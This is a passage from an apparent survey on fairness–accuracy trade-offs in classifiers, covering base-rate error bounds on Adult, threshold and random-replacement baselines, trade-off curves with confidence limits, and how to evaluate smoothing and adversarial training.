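The cut-off that gives equal errors also has the largest share of correct decisions that a small shift would reverse. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use this two-curve setting in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* to argue that fairness can weaken robustness. Equalising the errors moves the cut-off towards the compact class, where many cases lie close to it. They prove that, among all cut-offs between the two means, the fair one has the smallest average distance to the cases, and that a stronger fairness penalty never increases that distance. Robust training moves the cut-off the other way, so fairness and robustness conflict in this example.

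They found the same pattern in neural networks on three image datasets. As they increased the fairness penalty, gaps in error rates narrowed, average errors rose and images lay closer to the decision boundary. On a task with face photos, the share of correct predictions that an attack could reverse was up to 9% larger than for a network without the penalty. They suggest a loss function with an upper limit, so that a few badly misclassified cases cannot pull the boundary towards most of the data. They report that this makes the network less vulnerable to attack.

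The evidence is weaker for protected groups than the title suggests. Both the theory and the experiments treat the protected group and the output class as the same thing. In the experiments, a network that predicts ethnicity must be equally accurate for each ethnicity. Fairness in this work means equal error rates, and other measures may move the decision boundary elsewhere. For example, a parity constraint that mainly rejects more people from the better-off group can move it away from where people are concentrated.

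The results on Adult show no such conflict. Adding the parity budget to adversarial training slightly lowered the share of correct predictions that the strongest attack reversed, from 2.4% to 1.9% for logistic regression and from 3.3% to 3.0% for the network. For women alone, the share rose from 0.7% to 1.1% for logistic regression and stayed at 1.6% for the network. But adversarial training protected these models. A direct test on tabular data would attack a model trained with the parity constraint but without adversarial training, one of the two controls that Rivas and Frank left out.

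## When a fairness gain can be cheap

Rivas and Frank's parity budget lowered balanced accuracy on Adult by several points. How much of such a loss a better method could avoid depends on the data and the fairness measure. For demographic parity, counting gives part of the answer.

### What unequal base rates force

In the Adult dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the high-income label, according to *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019). A classifier that predicted every label correctly would have a true-positive rate of 100% for both sexes, so it would have no equal-opportunity gap. Its demographic-parity gap, however, would be 19.7 points, the difference between the two base rates.

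Now suppose that both sexes must get a yes at the same rate $s$. If a group has base rate $\pi$, the share of yeses differs from the share of high earners by $|s-\pi|$, and at least that share of the group must have a wrong prediction. Adding the two groups gives the bound that Zhao and Gordon prove:

$$\mathrm{Err}_M+\mathrm{Err}_W\;\ge\;|s-0.310|+|s-0.113|\;\ge\;0.197.$$

This sum counts both groups equally. To get the share of all people with a wrong prediction, we weight the groups by size. Men make up 67.3% of the records.

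| Rate of yeses for both sexes | Error among men, at least | Error among women, at least | Error overall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 11.3% | 24.6% |
| 11.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| 20.0% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 10.2% |
| 31.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.4% |

On Adult, the lowest total error at any common rate is 6.4%, which is the smaller group's share of the population times the difference in base rates. Raising women to the men's rate causes about half as many errors as lowering men to the women's rate, because there are about half as many women. In the hiring example, with two equal groups and base rates of 40% and 20%, the minimum is 10%. If the groups have equal base rates, it is zero. Allowing a gap between the groups' rates also lowers the minimum, to 0.327 × 9.7, or 3.2%, for a 10-point gap on Adult.

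This bound limits the total error, but it doesn't directly show how much accuracy an existing model must give up. Real models on Adult have error rates far above 6.4%, so a method may be able to close the gap mostly by changing who gets the wrong prediction. Zhao and Gordon tested this with adversarial debiasing, which trains the model to hide each person's sex, and increased the weight on that aim in steps.

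| Weight on hiding sex | Error | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 5, the gap fell by 15.7 points and the error rose by 0.9 points, about a tenth of the model's advantage over a constant classifier. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points more. The accuracy loss at a weight of 5 looks smaller than Rivas and Frank's partly because plain accuracy counts everyone equally, whereas balanced accuracy gives each high earner on Adult about three times the weight of a low earner. Zhao and Gordon don't report the spread over seeds, so the half-point steps in error may be partly chance.

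### Why the first points cost least

The loss of accuracy depends on how many people are near the cut-off. If someone has a 45% chance of a positive label, a no is right 55% of the time and a yes 45%, so changing a no to a yes loses 0.10 correct decisions on average. For someone with a 5% chance, the same change loses 0.90. Suppose a model on Adult switches a tenth of women from no to yes, which narrows the gap by 10 points. If each of these women has a 45% chance, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points. If each has a 5% chance, it falls by 2.9.

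Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, derive the most accurate classifier for any permitted demographic-parity gap. It uses a separate cut-off for each group and moves the smaller group's cut-off further, because each changed decision has a larger effect on a smaller group's rate of positive decisions. With the group sizes in Adult, if the cut-off for men rises from 50% to 60%, the cut-off for women should fall to 29%. The changes that reduce accuracy least are made first, so each further percentage point cut from the gap reduces accuracy more than the last.

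*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) proves that the cost curve has this shape, starting with a flat part where a fairness requirement loses no accuracy because the most accurate classifier already meets it. Beyond that, the loss depends on how closely the label is aligned with the protected attribute. In one of the paper's examples, a feature $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is positive when $x>0$, and a person belongs to the protected group when $x>t$. At $t=0$ the label and the group coincide, and the best classifier with equal selection rates is wrong for 50% of people. This falls to 17% at $t=0.5$ and 3% at $t=0.9$. Requiring equal opportunity loses no accuracy at any of these values, because the perfect classifier satisfies it.

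*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows, for a wide range of fairness measures, that the best possible trade-off between a decision maker's goals and fairness depends on the population, the value attached to each outcome and the fairness measure, but not on the design of the algorithm. Smoothing or adversarial training can therefore move a model closer to that limit but not past it.

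### When the baseline falls short of the curve

An ordinary model may be less accurate and less fair than its data allow, commonly because the sample is small. A method can then improve both accuracy and fairness. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how close a designer with limited data can get to the best trade-off, and find that the shortfall affects the groups unequally.

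German Credit has only 1,000 records, so a neural network can easily fit chance patterns in it, some of which may involve age or sex. Smoothing and adversarial training can both act as regularisers, which are techniques that discourage this. Smoothing averages over quirks that are narrower than the noise, and adversarial training discourages reliance on weak features. Regularisation may be why Peychev and colleagues' method was more accurate than its baseline on the earrings task.

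This kind of gain is real for anyone who would otherwise have used that baseline, but a standard regulariser might also have produced it. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites an earlier finding that tuning a model's settings sensibly can already improve fairness with no loss of performance. A logistic regression has little room to overfit on a dataset as large as Adult, and adversarial training made Rivas and Frank's model less accurate on clean data.

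The largest study of joint gains in accuracy and fairness concerns property taxes. US counties tax homes in proportion to an estimated value, and the estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 to measure the error of the estimates and their unfairness, defined as this tilt against cheaper homes. In each of 2,059 counties, it compares a linear model that used three features of a property with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. Adding public census data about the neighbourhood to models based on the counties' current valuations changed both measures significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

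These percentages exclude the many counties where at least one of the two measures did not change detectably. Smith and colleagues also stress that their baselines could be improved, and that trade-offs may be more common where agencies already work close to the best achievable accuracy. Few do. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. Better accuracy also did not guarantee better fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of expensive homes appealed against their valuations four times as often as owners of cheap homes, so successful appeals mostly corrected errors for people whom the system already favoured.

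The gains in the property-tax study came from extra information. Smoothing and adversarial training add no information, and noise hides some of what the model already has. The study therefore shows that fairness and accuracy can improve together, but not that perturbation methods can produce this result.

### When the measure does not conflict with the labels

Equal opportunity doesn't impose a minimum loss of accuracy as demographic parity does, but it can still reduce accuracy when the model predicts less well for one group. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with exam scores. In the advantaged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each of these four sets of people, and half of each group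 is qualified. The most accurate cut-off for the advantaged group is 2, which rejects 2.3% of its qualified members. The table shows three options for the disadvantaged group.

| Rule for the disadvantaged group | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate cut-off, 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Equal-opportunity cut-off, 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
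| Equal opportunity with a second test | 2.3% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

Closing the gap raises this group's error by 2.4 points. Adding the second test removes most of that increase, even though the test is weak, with qualified people scoring only one standard deviation higher than unqualified people. Raising the advantaged group's cut-off to 2.5 would also close the gap, but it would do so by raising that group's error by 1.4 points without helping the other group.

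In practice the cost can be too small to detect. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places:

- a county in Kansas that offers mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail
- safety inspections of rental housing in San Jose, California
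- support for the 10,000 students in San Salvador who are most likely to drop out, from about 300,000 a year
- help for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding target

They measured fairness by comparing groups' recall (the true-positive rate). Before any adjustment, the disparities ranged from 50% higher recall for white people in the jail programme to 250% in the student programme. They then chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number selected the same. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period.

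The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. In the jail programme, one point is five of the 500 people. The p-values for the differences ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. High p-values don't show that there was no loss, because a small study can miss a real one. The size of the differences is better evidence.

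Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the loss of accuracy was small, but they did not test them. When a programme selects only the people with the highest scores, there are many true positives just above and just below the cut-off, so swapping some people for others reduces accuracy only slightly. The models may also have predicted about equally well for each group.

Perturbation methods can similarly improve fairness with little loss of accuracy when the directions they make the model ignore carry no information about the label. This may be why SenSeI lost no balanced accuracy on Yurochkin and Sun's occupation task, since a biography's pronouns presumably add little to a description of the person's work. If the ignored direction does help predict the label, as proxies for sex do on Adult, ignoring it lowers accuracy.

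### When the labels are biased

Accuracy on the recorded labels can understate a fair model's quality if those labels are wrong. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses the case where qualified members of a disadvantaged group are wrongly recorded as unqualified.

Suppose group B has 200 applicants. Half score above a certain line on a test, and 80 of these are qualified. Of the 100 below the line, 20 are qualified. A biased manager has recorded half of the qualified applicants on each side of the line as unqualified, so only 40 people above the line and 10 below it are labeled qualified in the data.

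| Rule for group B | Accuracy on the recorded labels | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist everyone above the line | 65% | 80% |
| Reject everyone | 75% | 50% |

Ordinary training on the recorded labels rejects everyone in group B. Suppose group A has the same size and pattern of qualifications as group B, but its labels are correct. An equal-opportunity constraint then makes the model shortlist group B's applicants above the line, because if it rejected them all, it would also have to reject all of group A's qualified applicants. In group B, the constraint lowers accuracy by 10 points on the recorded labels and raises it by 30 points on the true ones.

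The better rule satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased data. The manager's errors do not depend on the test score, so 40 of the 50 people recorded as qualified (80%) are above the line, the same share as in group A. Requiring equalized odds would wrongly exclude this rule, because its false-positive rate on the recorded labels is 40% in group B and 20% in group A.

Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal true base rates, that the labels are equally noisy apart from the bias, and that data are unlimited. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and distributions, but still requires the most accurate classifier on the true data to be fair. If the groups really differ, the constraint may make the model less accurate on the true data.

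Testing this argument requires data with two sets of labels. One dataset of 856 students has both their actual exam results and human annotators' guesses. According to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), researchers had primed the annotators, which biased the guesses against male students. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, with five seeds and splits. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse than others on the actual results. The dataset is small and the bias was partly deliberate, so this is evidence that biased labels can create an apparent trade-off, but not that they usually do.

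Even moderate label bias may affect fairness substantially. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that changed positive training labels to negative for a disadvantaged group. Changing a fifth of these labels had a sizeable effect on the fairness of a logistic regression.

Dutta and colleagues make a related argument about features, assuming that the labels are correct but that the disadvantaged group's scores are a distorted measure of ability. In their example, if that group's unqualified members had scored 0 on average instead of 1, the equal-opportunity cut-off of 2.0 would also have been the most accurate one. They prove that such ideal data always exist for a fair classifier of this kind, so their existence is not evidence that any particular dataset is distorted.

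Whether the argument applies depends on what the label records. On COMPAS the label is a new arrest, which is an imperfect measure of a new offence and may depend on where police patrol. On Adult the label is the person's income. That label is correct even if discrimination lowered a woman's income, so a model that predicts a high income for a woman with a low one has made an error. Defrance and colleagues likewise treat the newer census tasks as free of label bias.

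Plain smoothing and ordinary adversarial training have no obvious way to correct biased labels, because they train on those labels and a person's neighbours in the data usually have labels with the same bias. Methods such as SenSR might do better because they make the model ignore group membership. In the example above, 80% of group A's applicants above the line are recorded as qualified, and 40% of group B's. If the groups are the same size, the combined rate is 60%, and a model that cannot tell the groups apart shortlists both. If group B makes up four fifths of the applicants, the combined rate is 48%, and the model rejects everyone. The correction also depends on the same line being right for both groups.

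### From one task to the next

Strict fairness greatly reduces accuracy on some tasks, and the size of the loss also depends on the method. Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods on ACSPublicCoverage, where ordinary training reached 78.8% accuracy. They required the rate of positive decisions in every group by sex, age and race to be within 10% of the overall rate. Only two of the ten methods met this requirement. Choosing a separate cut-off for each group after training gave 77.5% accuracy, a loss of 1.3 points. A method that repeatedly retrains the model on reweighted data gave 49.6%, far below the 70.2% from always predicting the majority class. A large loss in one paper may therefore come from the method rather than the task.

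A small accuracy loss may be due to the task rather than the method. SenSeI caused no measurable loss on the occupation task but lowered balanced accuracy by about six points on Adult, so someone who saw only the first result would expect the method not to reduce accuracy.

Rodolfa and colleagues present their four programmes as counterexamples to the assumption that improving fairness always reduces accuracy. They are good counterexamples, but weaker evidence about other tasks, because all four offer help to a small number of high-scoring cases and use a fairness measure that does not conflict with the labels. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where the data predict the outcome much better for one group than for another. They also expect larger losses where resources are less limited, because the cut-off is then lower and closing the same gap takes larger adjustments.

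## Measuring the cost with trade-off curves and simple baselines

Suppose a paper reports that a method lowered a model's accuracy from 85% to 83% and its demographic-parity gap from 18 points to 12. These figures don't show whether this is a good trade-off. Another method might reach the same 12-point gap while losing half a point of accuracy, or reach a 5-point gap while losing the same two points. To judge the trade-off, a reader has to know how small a gap other methods can reach at 83% accuracy.

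A trade-off curve gives that information for every level of accuracy. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it for a model class $\mathcal{H}$, such as neural networks of a given design:

$$\tau^*(\psi)=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\Phi(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{acc}(h)\ge\psi.$$

Here $\Phi(h)$ is the fairness gap of model $h$, $\mathrm{acc}(h)$ is its accuracy and $\psi$ is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The curve never falls as $\psi$ rises, because a stricter requirement can only rule models out. If a constant classifier meets the requirement, the smallest achievable gap is zero. With accuracy on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, every model lies on or above the curve. A model on the curve has the smallest gap achievable without losing more accuracy.

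Both quantities are defined over the whole population, so a sample gives only an estimate of the curve. The curve also differs between datasets, for the reasons in the previous section. Simple baselines give a first idea of where it lies.

### Random replacement

Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, proposed a baseline that makes no attempt to be fair in any useful sense. It takes an ordinary model's predictions, picks some of them at random and replaces those with the majority class. Suppose the ordinary model has 85% accuracy and an 18-point gap, and the majority class makes up 75% of cases. If the share replaced is $r$, the expected results are

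$$\text{accuracy}=(1-r)\times 85+r\times 75,\qquad \text{gap}=(1-r)\times 18.$$

Replacement shrinks the gap because it affects both groups equally. If the majority class is "no", each group keeps a share $1-r$ of its positive predictions, so the difference between the groups' positive rates is also multiplied by $1-r$.

| Share replaced | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 18.0 points |
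| 20% | 83% | 14.4 points |
| 50% | 80% | 9.0 points |
| 100% | 75% | 0 points |

A method that reaches 83% accuracy with a 14.4-point gap is therefore no better than random replacement. The method with a 12-point gap is better than random replacement, but its improvement is 2.4 points rather than 6. Random replacement also only levels down, because nobody who had a no gets a yes.

The same calculation works for balanced accuracy, with 50% in place of 75%, and for the equal-opportunity gap. The table shows the results of applying it to the clean Adult results from earlier sections. The gap is the demographic-parity gap by sex in the first four rows, and the root mean square of the gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates for SenSR and SenSeI.

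| Method | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, method | Gap, ordinary | Gap, random replacement at the method's balanced accuracy | Gap, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, logistic regression | 76.5 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial training, network | 78.3 | 77.5 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| Adversarial training with parity budget, logistic regression | 76.5 | 69.1 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
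| Adversarial training with parity budget, network | 78.3 | 74.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| SenSR | 82.9 | 78.9 | 17.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| SenSeI | 82.9 | 76.8 | 17.9 | 14.6 | 4.3 |

Ordinary adversarial training did no better than random replacement for either model. The other four results beat the baseline easily.

A method can also beat random replacement on one fairness gap and do worse on another. Delobelle and colleagues' combined system lost 2.5 points of accuracy on Adult. Its demographic-parity gap was 3.1 points, while random replacement with the same accuracy loss would have left a gap of about 12. But its equal-opportunity gap was 17.9 points, and random replacement would have left about 7.

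Random replacement is a much weaker baseline when the aim is individual fairness. In the one-feature example from the section on smoothing, the lottery brought the chances of two applicants with opposite decisions within 0.02 of each other and was still right 84% of the time. Random replacement would have to overwrite 98% of all decisions to do the same for that pair, reducing accuracy to 51%.

Fairea builds its baseline by replacing predictions in steps of 10%, from none to all, and averaging over many runs. It then places a method in one of five regions. A method may improve both accuracy and fairness, worsen both, or raise accuracy while widening the gap. If it narrows the gap but loses accuracy, Fairea counts the trade-off as good when it beats the baseline and poor when it does not. Replacing predictions with the majority class gives the strictest baseline. Fairea's code repository also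 covers replacement with random labels and with a fixed label. In the example above, replacing a fifth of the predictions with coin flips would give the same 14.4-point gap but an accuracy of 78%.

Hort and colleagues tested 12 established fairness methods and found that 15% of the results were worse than the baseline, while another 34% lost accuracy and widened the fairness gap. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* extended the test to 17 methods on eight tasks, with 50 runs of each. A quarter of the results were worse on both accuracy and fairness. The most reliable method, which only reweights the training examples, beat the baseline or improved both in 77% of cases, and the least reliable did so in 13%.

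More recent methods usually beat the Fairea baseline. *MirrorFair* (2024), which combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on counterfactual data, beat it in 93% of cases, compared with 88% for the best earlier method. The baseline can therefore expose a bad method, but it is little help in choosing among good ones.

The baseline also fails when fairness means equal error rates. On Adult, replacing every prediction with "low income" gives the wrong answer for 31% of men and 11% of women, a 20-point gap in error rates.

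### Group-specific thresholds

A more demanding baseline keeps the ordinary model and gives each group its own cut-off. Zeng and colleagues, whose result on the most accurate classifier the previous section described, turned it into a simple procedure for demographic parity. Train any model that outputs a probability of a positive label. Then set the cut-offs for the two groups to

$$\frac12+\frac{t}{2p_1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12-\frac{t}{2p_0},$$

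where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the groups' shares of the population and group 1 has the higher rate of positive predictions. At $t=0$ this is the ordinary classifier. As $t$ grows, the gap can only shrink until it reaches zero, so a one-dimensional search finds the value that gives any chosen gap. One trained model therefore yields a whole curve, at almost no extra computation.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this kind of baseline against dedicated methods for equalized odds. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to the threshold method because researchers typically required exact equality from it but only approximate equality from its rivals, and often gave the rivals a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version that allows a gap of any chosen size. To compare the underlying models fairly, they used a procedure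 they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group-specific cut-offs that maximise its accuracy with no regard for fairness. This measures how good the model's scores are once the fairness constraint is removed.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" trained 1,000 models on each of five ACS tasks, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. It measured the fairness gap as the largest difference in true-positive or false-positive rates between any two of four racial groups. It then picked the model with the highest validation accuracy when cut-offs were set without regard to fairness, and varied that model's cut-offs to trace a curve. On test data, this curve matched or beat all 1,000 models on every task, within 95% confidence intervals. The pattern held across 11 settings and 11,000 models,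 including further experiments with two racial groups and with a medical survey.

On three of the five tasks in this experiment, a dedicated fairness method produced the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy. But its advantage was more accurate scores, which unprocessing and new cut-offs could then turn into any trade-off. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may partly explain this, since one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

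The result covers tabular data and equalized odds, and none of the methods was smoothing or adversarial training. It depends on the ordinary model's scores being close to the true probabilities. Gradient-boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees) probably achieve this on census data, but scores for photos or text may be less accurate.

Some organisations also cannot use the baseline, because it requires each person's group at the time of the decision. Fallah and colleagues point out that US lending law is commonly interpreted as forbidding different models for different groups, and that employment law discourages them. But Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a method that does not use the protected attribute still applies group-specific thresholds, because other features reveal the group. Even where a lender is not allowed to use such thresholds, they are still a useful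 measure of what the scores allow.

Unprocessing would also be a good diagnostic for perturbation methods. Adversarial training on Adult made the models predict fewer high incomes, which can by itself narrow the demographic-parity gap. If a researcher gave such a model its most accurate cut-offs and the old gap came back, the method would only have moved the cut-offs. If the gap stayed small, the method would have changed what the model learned from the data.

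### One network for the whole curve

Fairness methods that add a penalty to the training loss usually need a separate model for each point on the trade-off curve. Taufiq and colleagues train a single network instead. Their loss is the usual prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times a smooth approximation of the fairness gap. Researchers ordinarily fix $\lambda$ before training, but this procedure repeatedly draws a random $\lambda$ and feeds it to the network as an extra input, which rescales and shifts the network's internal features. The network thus learns how to behave for every value of $\lambda$. After training, the user enters different values of $\lambda$ and records the accuracy and the gap for each. The single network took about 105 minutes, compared with roughly 100 minutes for each of the 40 networks in the conventional approach.

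A trade-off curve computed from a test set is only an estimate. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one network for COMPAS on two test samples, and at accuracies between 62% and 66%, it looked clearly less fair on one sample than on the other. They therefore put confidence intervals around the curve, using calibration data held out from training.

The upper limit needs few assumptions. From $n$ calibration records, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) gives a margin for accuracy of

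$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), with a tenth of the dataset used for calibration, the margin is 2.0 points on Adult, 5.5 on COMPAS and 13.6 on German Credit. Sharper methods give narrower intervals, but any interval will be wide with only 100 borrowers, as in the German Credit calibration set. If a network's accuracy is at least 82% and its gap at most 13 points after allowing for such margins, the trade-off curve at 82% accuracy cannot be higher than 13 points, because the network itself achieves both. This holds even if the network is badly trained, although the limit is then loose.

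The lower limit is harder to set because the network may be less fair than the best model of its class, by an unknown amount. Taufiq and colleagues estimate this shortfall by training a few extra networks, usually two, in the conventional way. If any of them beats the curve, they lower the limit by the largest difference. This happened for two of their 12 curves. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the shortfall becomes negligible as the training data grow.

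The two limits divide the chart into three regions. A method above the upper limit is suboptimal, meaning that some other model very probably has a smaller gap and at least the same accuracy. A method between the limits is plausible, and any apparent weakness may be sampling error. A result below the lower limit is unlikely and suggests an error or a lower limit that is too high. The "suboptimal" label is more reliable than the others because it doesn't depend on how well the network was trained.

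Taufiq and colleagues applied this to seven other ways of reducing gaps on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. The table shows the rounded percentage of each method's results in each region, over three fairness measures.

| Method | Suboptimal | Plausible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 45 ± 7 | 51 | 3 |
| Adjusting an ordinary model's outputs | 35 ± 5 | 65 | 0 |
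| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33 ± 10 | 66 | 0 |
| Repeated retraining under a constraint | 21 ± 10 | 79 | 0 |
| Linear penalty | 14 ± 6 | 85 | 1 |
| Penalty using a smoothed estimate of the score distribution | 3 ± 6 | 97 | 0 |
| A separate network for each $\lambda$ | 2 ± 2 | 98 | 0 |

The second row seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, who found that adjusting an ordinary model's outputs matched every other method they tested. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Cruz and Hardt began with the best of 1,000 models, nearly always gradient-boosted trees, on large census datasets. Taufiq and colleagues began with neural networks, on data that included photos and text, and used a different adjustment method. Thresholds are therefore a strong baseline when the ordinary model is well tuned. A researcher who tunes a new method for weeks but applies thresholds to a default model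 will make the new method look better than it is.

### Limited data and the best possible curve

Fallah and colleagues study how far a model trained on limited data lands from the trade-off its designer chose. In their setting, one linear model serves two groups, and fairness means a small difference between the groups' average squared errors. The designer weights one group's error by $\lambda$ and the other's by $1-\lambda$, and each $\lambda$ corresponds to one point on the trade-off curve. With a finite sample, the fitted model misses the chosen point, and one group's error can rise while the other's falls. A designer who chose equal weights may get a model that behaves as if one group had been given more weight.

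The size of this miss depends on how many people each group contributes. Fallah and colleagues find that when the two groups' features predict the outcome in very different ways, the designer should collect similar numbers from each, even if the objective gives one group more weight. They also bound the miss for every point on the curve at once, which matters because authors often look at a curve before choosing which point to discuss. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The 95% guarantee on Taufiq and colleagues' intervals, by contrast, holds for one accuracy level at a time.

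Another way to estimate the curve needs no new model at all. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, start from soft labels, which give each person's probability of a positive label instead of a yes or no. Take eight applicants, four in each group:

| | Soft labels | Shortlisted at a cut-off of 0.50 | Shortlisted with separate cut-offs |
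|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 (cut-off 0.61) |
| Group B | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 (cut-off 0.39) |

A yes for someone with a soft label of 0.9 is wrong with probability 0.1, and a no for someone at 0.2 is wrong with probability 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.50, these probabilities add up to 2.0 expected errors among eight people, or 25%, and the gap is 50 points. No classifier can have a lower expected error on these people. The separate cut-offs reverse the decisions for the applicants at 0.6 and 0.4, which adds 0.2 expected errors each, so the gap falls to zero and the error rises to 30%. Reversing only one of the two decisions gives a 25-point gap and an error of 27.5%.

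Sharma and colleagues do this with thousands of soft labels, using one part of the data to set the cut-offs and the rest to measure the error and the gap. They prove that the estimates converge on the true values when the soft labels are correct. In tests on simulated data, images labelled by many people, and Adult, their curve lay below the results of the trained methods they compared. The exception was a method that computes its own lower limit for demographic parity, and they argue that this limit is not the best achievable trade-off.

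The estimate depends on the soft labels. For Adult, Sharma and colleagues took them from a logistic regression, and if such a model is overconfident, the calculation will understate the lowest possible error. The curve also describes the best conceivable classifier, which may be better than any model that can be trained on the available data. Taufiq and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried on Adult reached a theoretical limit of this kind from earlier work. Distance from a curve for the same model class is therefore a better measure of whether a method wasted accuracy than distance from the best possible curve, which measures the room for improvement.

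### Sweeping the noise or the perturbation limit

The noise level $\sigma$ controls the strength of smoothing, and the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ controls the strength of adversarial training. Each value gives only one point on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, so a researcher has to vary the setting to get a curve.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test parts, and use the same split for every method.
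2. Tune the ordinary model properly and record its accuracy and gaps.
3. Train the perturbation method at a range of settings, for example 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations of each feature. Zero is ordinary training, and the largest value should bring the model close to a constant classifier.
4. Do the same for the baselines, with as many attempts at tuning as the new method gets.
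5. Choose a few accuracy levels in advance. For each one, pick the setting with the smallest gap on the validation data among those that are accurate enough.
6. Evaluate the chosen settings once on the test data.

For adversarial training, the search's reach has to grow with the limit $\varepsilon$. Rivas and Frank's search could move a feature by at most 0.1, so raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing the steps would leave the training unchanged and produce a misleadingly flat curve. For smoothing, the researcher should state whether the curve shows the accuracy after a cut-off or the lottery's accuracy.

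Choosing settings on the test data can produce an apparent gain when there is no real one. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have the same true gap, and each measured gap has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will on average be 3.7 points below the true gap.

Methods rarely have the same accuracy, but we can compare them by interpolating between models. If we randomly assign each person to one of two models, the accuracy and each group's rate of positive predictions are averages of the two models' values, weighted by the assignment probabilities. Random replacement is the special case where one of the models is constant. Suppose group-specific thresholds give a 10-point gap at 84% accuracy and a 6-point gap at 82.5%. Mixing these two models gives a gap of about 7.3 points at 83% accuracy. The method from the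 start of this section has a 12-point gap at the same accuracy, which is 2.4 points smaller than with random replacement and 4.7 points larger than with the thresholds.

Comparing methods at equal accuracy can also change the conclusions drawn from published results. On Adult, SenSR's group gap by sex was 6.8 points and that of adversarial debiasing was 8.2, but SenSR's balanced accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Random replacement would bring adversarial debiasing down to SenSR's balanced accuracy and cut its gap to 7.5, which reduces SenSR's lead from 1.4 points to 0.7. The original gaps have standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5. SenSeI still leads after the same adjustment, with a gap of 4.3 against 7.0 for adversarial debiasing.

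### Scales and imbalanced labels

Percentages can make random replacement look like a good method. Replacing a fifth of the predictions shrinks the gap by 20% and lowers accuracy from 85% to 83%, a relative drop of only 2.4%, but the model also loses 20% of its advantage over a constant classifier. Charts can also mislead if the accuracy axis starts at zero, which makes every loss look small, or covers only a point or two, which exaggerates it. A clearer chart runs from the constant classifier's accuracy to the ordinary model's on one axis, and from no gap to the ordinary model's gap on the other. Random replacement is then a straight diagonal line for every dataset, and it is easy to see how far a method falls below it.

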